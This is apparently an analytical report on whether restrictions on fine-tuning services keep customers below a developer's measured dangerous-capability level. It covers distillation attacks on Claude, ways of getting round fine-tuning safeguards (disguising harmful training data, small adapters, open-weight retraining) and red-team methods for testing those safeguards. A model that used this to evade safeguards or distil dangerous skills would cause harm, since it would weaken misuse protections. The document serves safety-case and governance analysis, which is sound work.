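|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Average of legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Harvey's test of legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning | 66.6 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Training closed most of the gap with Opus 4.8, a strong closed model, in the areas that Thomson Reuters cared about. However, the company had a good deal of control over how it measured this, because its staff built 20 of the tests. On seven legal tests that are open to other developers, the trained model's average rose from 63.2 to 69.6, still below Opus 4.8's average of 72.5.

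LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) also found the results more mixed than the company's headline suggested, and pointed out that Thomson came last in coding. Chen and colleagues weren't trying to improve coding, and the model got slightly worse at it. Its score on a test of command-line work fell from 54.0% to 48.3%. This matters for security because hacking depends on those skills. The legal gains show that an outside company can add a large amount of professional skill to a model it didn't build, but not that the same method would produce a better hacker.

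The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. Chen and colleagues estimate that it used about 88,000 B200 chip-hours, or about $5 per chip-hour. The whole effort cost around $40 million, including staff, experts and earlier experiments. The technical team had no more than three dozen people, and its cluster never had more than 368 chips.

Besides money, Lorica notes, the company had several trillion tokens of its own content and more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Few organisations could match that in any field. The company's own model, Thomson, handles only 5% to 10% of the work in its legal assistant, CoCounsel, and the company still pays for closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which CoCounsel relies on.

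When a trained model's weights are published, other people can benefit from the training without repeating it. Thomson Reuters has published Thomson-1.0-Small, a smaller version with 35 billion weights. According to Thomson Reuters' *Thomson 1.0 Small*, it took about 35,000 chip-hours to train. It scored 73.4% on Harvey's test, against 69.5% for the model it started from. A lawyer who downloads it gets that gain without paying for training. Publishing a model trained for a dangerous task would give the same advantage to everyone who downloaded it.

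### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The value of the open-weight route depends on how good the starting models are. In Chen and colleagues' comparison from August 2026, the best untuned open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI). It averaged 77.2%, 2.3 points below Opus 4.8. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Opus 4.8 in coding, 66.8% to 57.4%.

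That probably understates the gap as of December 2026. Nearly half of the tests were on legal tasks, and the average left out some stronger closed models that were already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since. Thomson Reuters also has an interest in showing that open-weight models are good enough, because its product depends on one.

The open-weight models that customers can train also keep improving. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has changed Thomson's base model many times and will keep doing so as better ones appear. A customer can repeat its training on each new open-weight model with data it already has. So a developer that finds open-weight models too weak to let customers exceed its capability limit would need to check again every few months.

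### Training an open-weight model on a closed model's answers

In distillation, a customer collects a closed model's answers and uses them as training examples for an open-weight model. The closed model doesn't change, but the open-weight model, which the closed model's developer doesn't control, gains some of its ability.

The method is common and often legitimate. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that developers use it to make cheap versions of their own models. But Anthropic also accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on Claude without permission, and counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

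In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, saying that six companies, including Alibaba and Z.AI, had together extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

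Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the 200 billion that Thomson Reuters used for continued pre-training, but it is much more data than the 6,000 labelled pairs that taught GPT-4.1 to predict which research ideas would succeed. Each token is also likely to be more useful than a token of ordinary text, because a strong model has already worked out the answer.

Anthropic has since reported early evidence that its new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, October 2026). The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range.

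That is a large reduction, but it measures the amount of data, not what a model can learn from it. If a campaign of 16 million exchanges shrank by the same proportion, 160,000 to 1.6 million would remain. That might be far too few to copy a model's general ability but more than enough to teach one narrow skill. Anthropic's figures also cover only its own models, while a distiller can use several developers' models at once.

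It's unclear how much distillation explains the small gap between open-weight and closed models. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats how much the companies benefit as the central question raised by Anthropic's accusations. Chen and colleagues point to two other causes. They think that scaling up pre-training no longer brings big improvements, so the richest companies have lost part of their advantage, and that knowledge about how to build strong models spreads quickly, as it did after DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1.

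Thomson improved without large-scale distillation, which supports the view that distillation is only one of several causes. But Thomson started from a Qwen model, and the agencies say that Alibaba used distillation to improve the Qwen models. Thomson Reuters may therefore have benefited indirectly from distillation, though it chose not to use it.

In distillation, the student rarely outperforms the teacher, and this is the property that matters most for the upper-bound claim. Chen and colleagues give it as one reason not to rely on distillation. A model that learned only from Claude's answers would probably stay below Claude's level, and so below whatever Anthropic measured after removing the refusals. The student also can't copy answers that Claude refuses to give, although general skill at programming or chemistry may still carry over.

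A distilled model doesn't inherit the teacher model's safeguards, and Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled hacking abilities from leading American models. The distilled model's owner can also keep training it with private data and a good grader, at which point neither the teacher's abilities nor the restrictions on any closed service limit it.

### Tools and software around an untuned model

A customer can often get better results from a closed model without training anything. Software can search a private archive for the model, let it run programs, or have it check and rewrite its own work. None of this involves the fine-tuning service, so limits on epochs and adapters don't affect these methods.

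The proof that customers can't beat the developer's best possible result assumes that both give the model the same tools. If h stands for the tools, the score becomes g(m, s, d, h), and the proof holds only if the developer has every tool that a customer has. That condition fails when a company has its own simulator or laboratory database, even if the company never fine-tunes a model. The company can also fine-tune a model within the service's limits and then give it better tools than the developer used in its test.

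Lorica reports the results of an internal coding test at C3 AI, a software company whose programming system doesn't appear in public training data. Models that could only look up the documentation passed 11% of the tasks. With agents and tools added, the strongest closed models passed about 60%, but each response took around two minutes, a delay that may not matter to an attacker. C3 AI also decided to train its own models, partly because looking up information isn't the same as having learned how a system works.

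Chen and colleagues provide a direct comparison with training. They had untuned Qwen3.5 write three answers to each question, then read all three and write a final one. They tested this on four groups of tasks, covering legal reasoning, legal questions from practitioners, correcting contracts and factual accuracy:

| Model and method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen3.5, one answer | 65.1 |
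| Untuned Qwen3.5, combining several answers | 71.2 |
| Thomson, one answer | 71.9 |
| Thomson, combining several answers | 73.9 |

Generating extra answers with the untuned model produced 6.1 points of improvement, almost as much as the 6.8 points from the whole training programme. The untuned model costs about four times as much to use this way, and the extra expense recurs with every question, while training happens only once. Training is therefore the better choice for a company with millions of documents to review, but generating extra answers is far cheaper for someone with one important question. Anyone who can send requests to a closed model can use the same method, although a stronger model might gain less.

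The totals were similar, but the results varied by task. Training helped most with correcting contracts, where Thomson scored 56.3% and the untuned model scored 52.9% with combined answers. On factual accuracy, the untuned model's combined answers did slightly better than a single answer from Thomson.

The evidence for Thomson Reuters' own search tools is less clear. In a blind comparison of answers to legal questions, experts preferred the full system to a version that could search only the news, by 57% to 24%. But against a version with no tools, the full system won 41% of comparisons and lost 40%. If the legal databases were the main reason for the first result, the full system should have won the second comparison easily, so searching only the news may have made the answers worse than using no tools.

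Developers can include tools in their tests, but they have to guess which tools customers will build, and customers keep building better ones after the tests end.

### Whether higher costs and weaker models protect the ceiling

A defender of premise 5 could reply that these routes cost more than a fine-tuning service or start from weaker models. Cost is an obstacle for some people. Jesson's reinforcement fine-tuning job on OpenAI's service cost about $169, while Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year and Thomson Reuters spent tens of millions.

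But $40 million is too high an estimate of what a newcomer would spend. Most of it paid for research and software that Thomson Reuters can use again, and Chen and colleagues have published much of what they learned. The $450,000 for the final run is too low an estimate, because a newcomer would still need data, tests and skilled staff. A narrower project could cost well below either figure, since a group interested in one task wouldn't have to preserve a model's ability in tax, journalism and several languages. The model would still need some general ability, because a task such as breaking into a network requires many skills.

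Services such as Tinker further lower the cost of small training runs. A customer no longer has to buy chips or hire people to run them, and can start with a small model and a few thousand examples. At that scale, almost any customer who can write a training program can realistically train an open-weight model instead of using a closed fine-tuning service.

Whether open-weight models are weaker depends on which closed models customers can train. The newest one on OpenAI's own service, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Chen and colleagues consider untuned Qwen3.5 broadly comparable to the best closed models of November 2025, which were much stronger than GPT-4.1. An OpenAI customer who wants to add a capability would therefore usually do better to start from an open-weight model, which also allows more settings and has no limit on adapter size. Google's customers have more reason to stay with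 a closed model because they can train Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026. A developer that protects its closed models by offering only old ones for training makes open-weight models more attractive to its customers.

The costs also fall hardest on the customers who were least likely to pass the ceiling. An amateur with no special data probably can't outdo the developer on a restricted service and can't afford to retrain a large open-weight model. A specialist company or a government laboratory may have a valuable private archive and the money to train on it elsewhere. Premise 5 is therefore weakest for the same customers as premises 2 and 3. It holds for amateurs only until somebody publishes a suitable model they can download.

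## What the restrictions can support in a safety case

A safety case argues that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", in the words of the British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A restricted fine-tuning service is part of a model's environment. If a safety case relies on the restrictions, the developer has to revisit the case whenever the restrictions change.

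### Claims about the model and claims about the service

A developer might make either of these claims about a dangerous task:

- The model can't do this, even after fine-tuning.
- Customers can't train the model to do this through our service.

The claim about the model is an inability claim, supported mainly by thorough testing. Changing the service can't make this claim false, although a change may reveal that the claim was already false. The claim about the service is a safeguard claim. It can be true even if the model would become dangerous when fine-tuned with fewer restrictions, so the developer needs evidence that the restrictions work and will keep working.

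The upper-bound claim is based on a measurement of the model's capabilities, but it becomes a claim about a safeguard when it relies on the service to keep customers below the measured level.

EU guidance makes a similar distinction. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A developer can contest that classification by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model that has those capabilities, but it lets the developer count them towards its duty to reduce risk. Limits on epochs or adapters could therefore help a developer meet that duty, but they wouldn't change the model's classification.

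### Five changes that test the claims

| Change | Claim about the model | Claim about the service |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a training method | Survives if the developer's test covered that method well | Needs new evidence |
| The provider opens a stronger model to tuning | Survives for the old model only | Survives for the old model only |
| A partner offers the model with different checks | Survives | Survives for the developer's own service only |
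| Someone steals the weights | Survives if the test allowed for unrestricted training | Still true, but irrelevant to the thief |
| The developer publishes the weights | Survives if the test allowed for unrestricted training, including with later methods | Still true, but irrelevant to anyone with a copy |

Suppose a provider that has offered only supervised fine-tuning adds reinforcement fine-tuning. If the developer had already tried reinforcement learning with good graders, its evidence about the model still applies. But its evidence about the service doesn't cover the new option, because it came from customers, or people acting as customers, who could use only supervised fine-tuning.

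A claim about "our service" is ambiguous when a partner also offers fine-tuning. Microsoft's customers can train some of OpenAI's models under Microsoft's own limits and checks, so a claim about OpenAI's service doesn't automatically cover them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes this kind of ambiguity in a checklist of things that can undermine an inability argument. The checklist also covers whether separate safety cases rest on compatible assumptions. A claim about a fine-tuning service assumes that the weights are secure, so the developer needs a security case that supports this assumption.

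A published model is available to everyone and nobody can recall it, whereas thieves may keep a stolen model to themselves. Goemans and colleagues note that an open release may therefore require more foresight and a more future-proof risk analysis.

### Evidence that the restrictions work

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed template for a safeguard argument. In it, a hypothetical developer sells an assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes to get past the safeguards. It then estimates how much this delay would reduce the harm that attackers cause.

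The calculation uses this relationship:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, Q is how many a day the attacker could make without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. The two functions give the attacker's chance of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. For example, with invented numbers, an attacker who needs 60 answers and could get two a day without safeguards would take 30 days. If evasion takes another 45 days, the attacker needs 75 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer then estimates how many attackers would keep trying for that long.

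The method would need two changes for a fine-tuning service. First, it would need to count most of the effort of evasion at the start instead of adding it for each request, because an attacker who gets one dangerous tuned model through the checks can ask it many questions. Second, it would need to account for restrictions that do more than delay an attacker. An attacker who needs a large adapter or a model that isn't on the service's list may never get the dangerous capability from that service, however long they keep trying.

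A red team for a fine-tuning service would therefore work under a customer's restrictions, with the same models, settings, graders and screening. It would plot the best dangerous-capability score it had reached after a week, a month and three months. If the score were still rising at the end, the developer would know that a more patient customer could go further.

If the provider closes a red team's account after one rejected file, the team learns little about the other restrictions. Clymer and colleagues deal with the same problem by letting the team continue and adding a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The same approach would work for rejected training files.

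The example safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000, and the paper describes its risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A good result from a similar red team wouldn't support a claim about a company with a private archive.

### Whether the restrictions last

Premise 6 is that the restrictions stay in place for as long as anyone relies on the claim. But they are product decisions, and providers change them in both directions. Google loosened its restrictions in November 2026 by opening Gemini 3.8 Flash to supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI tightened its own by closing its fine-tuning service to new customers, and it plans to stop all new jobs in January 2027.

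Clymer and colleagues include a version of premise 6 in their safety case, claiming that safeguards will stay in place or improve. They support this with the developer's commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement is less reassuring for a fine-tuning service, because the most likely person to remove a restriction is a product manager at the developer. Raising a limit on training data may look like a routine improvement, and the people who approve the change may not know that a safety case depends on the limit. A developer could prevent this by listing every restriction its safety case relies on and requiring the safety team to approve any change to them.

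Restrictions can also become less effective even if they stay the same. After a release, many more people look for ways around the safeguards than did during testing, and one of them may publish a method that others can copy. For fine-tuning, this could be a way to disguise harmful data or to add more capability with a small adapter.

The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing throughout the deployment and allows itself one month to correct a problem. In one simulation, an attack that defeats all the safeguards becomes public, and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, so one month is fast enough. The three-month figure depends on the example's assumptions, especially that attackers need a long time to cause harm. A tuned model that could find and exploit software flaws within days would leave the developer much less time to respond.

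Tightening the restrictions again doesn't undo what customers did while the restrictions were loose. The provider would also have to find the models customers trained in that period, and test or withdraw them. The provider can do this because it hosts the models, but withdrawing them has a commercial cost. Goemans and colleagues list developers' strong incentives against shutting down or withdrawing a model as one way a safety case can fail. A customer may also have saved the tuned model's answers and used them to train an open-weight model.

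### What a careful claim would state

A useful claim about a service would be narrow enough for someone to check. It would identify the model version and the training methods, and state the largest job the service allows, preferably as a total across successive jobs. It would also give the margin between the measured capability and the dangerous level, and list the changes that require a new test. Here is an invented example:

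> This claim covers the March version of Model K and its supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning through the developer's own service. On the developer's virology test, 60 is the dangerous level. The model scores 41 when it doesn't refuse. A red team with $200,000 and three months raised the score to 48 under the restrictions customers face. The developer allows 7 more points for customers who do better than the red team, which leaves a margin of 5 points below the dangerous level. The service trains adapters up to rank 16 and limits any tuned model to 300 million training tokens, counting every epoch and every earlier job. The claim excludes customers with private virology data, partners' services and stolen weights. It expires after six months, or sooner if the developer updates the model, adds a training method or type of grader, raises a limit or loosens its screening. The developer will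 repeat the test before making any of these changes. The claim also ends if any tuned model scores above 52, in which case the developer will suspend fine-tuning of Model K until it has repeated the test.

The 7-point allowance is the weakest number in this example because the developer has to estimate it. The developer can improve the estimate by recording how much earlier models' best known scores rose in the months after their tests. If three earlier models' scores rose by 3, 5 and 9 points, an allowance of 7 would have been too small for one of them.

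The limit of 52 works only if the developer also runs the virology test on customers' fine-tuned models, at least when the training data covers a relevant subject.

The exclusions matter as much as the numbers, because someone who reads only that customers can't reach 60 might assume that this includes virology laboratories, about which the developer has no evidence. The developer could refuse to train this model on virology data from anyone, or make a separate argument for laboratories whose identity and purpose it has checked.

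### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers much of what a claim like this would need. According to the European Commission, independent experts prepared the voluntary Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, and this chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models.

Developers that sign the Code commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that keeps the risk of underestimating a model low. Their elicitation must also be at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. The Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this, alongside better prompts, tools and more computing power when the model is used. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight AI companies' practices with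 this part of the Code and also gives fine-tuning as an example of a suitable measure.

It's unclear how the matching rule applies to a restricted service. A developer might argue that a weak test is enough because a misuser who can choose only the number of epochs has weak elicitation abilities. A better reading is that developers should test the model without the restrictions and then measure separately how much the restrictions help, because the Code also requires them to report how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the fully elicited model. They couldn't make that comparison properly if their only test included the restrictions.

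The Code also has rules for the second measurement. Safeguards have to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and the depth of testing should reflect how much the safety argument depends on the safeguards. Developers also have to consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective, which is close to premise 6. A developer that relies heavily on its adapter limit would therefore need to test that limit thoroughly.

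The safety margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That may be enough for a standard test, but it is short compared with the time a determined customer could spend on one task.

Developers also have to report the foreseeable conditions under which their argument would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or if the model's capabilities or what people can do with it change materially, for example through further post-training. A developer could commit itself to retesting by listing new fine-tuning options among these conditions.

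However, the safety chapter never mentions customer fine-tuning services. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish any required reassessment before releasing the change, but it's unclear whether this applies to adding a training method, which doesn't change the model until customers use it. It's also unclear whether thousands of small customer fine-tuning jobs count as "further post-training". The Code does mention changes in user access as a possible trigger for lighter evaluations, and new fine-tuning options could naturally be included there.

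Stolen weights get more attention. Developers have to set a security goal that covers attackers including outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. They don't have to meet these security commitments for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Stealing such a model would add little to what attackers can already get.

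### When the customer becomes the provider

The AI Act requires providers to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) both give this threshold, and the FAQ adds that most fine-tuning falls below it.

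Customers often don't know how much computing power the original training used. If they can't estimate it either and the model is in the systemic-risk category, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

By a rough calculation, a fine-tuning job falls far below the limit. For a given model, training compute is approximately proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose the developer trained the original on 10 trillion tokens. A customer who trained on Google's largest file, about 250 million tokens, for 50 epochs would process 12.5 billion tokens, or 0.125% of the original amount. Reaching a third would take about 267 such jobs. Even the 200 billion tokens that Thomson Reuters used for continued pre-training would be 2% of the original amount.

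The threshold measures the amount of training, which is weak evidence of what the model learned. Makora used only about 100 prompts to greatly improve GPT-5's ability to write programs for graphics chips. A customer could therefore add an important capability while staying far below the threshold. The Commission describes the threshold as primarily forward-looking and acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it.

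The developer seems to remain responsible for modifications below the threshold. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds this implicit in the guidelines, with a possible exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name. The Commission also justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

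When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider rather than the customer may count as the one who modified it. The Commission says this depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor when someone fine-tunes through an API. On an ordinary fine-tuning service, the provider controls the weights. If the tuned model counts as the provider's own work, it is part of the original model's life cycle, and the provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing the model's risks throughout that cycle.

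These guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act's summer 2026 amendments, still refers companies to the guidelines.

### Developers' policies on new fine-tuning options

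OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can call for a new assessment. But a provider enables fine-tuning for a model once and may then change the options many times. A larger adapter, a higher data limit or a grader that runs on the customer's own servers could each matter more than the original launch. A policy that listed these changes and set how large each must be to require retesting would let outsiders check whether the developer had followed it.

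OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is closer to the wording of the EU Code, but leaves open whether customers' fine-tuning can lead to an updated safety report. OpenAI could state whether such fine-tuning counts as a reason for an update, and whether the company assesses each tuned model separately or the most capable one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends a strong argument about the risk from the company's products. If Anthropic added a fine-tuning option, it would have to check that the argument still held, even without a rule specifically about fine-tuning. This approach is more flexible than a list of triggers, but it relies on someone noticing that a product change affects the argument.
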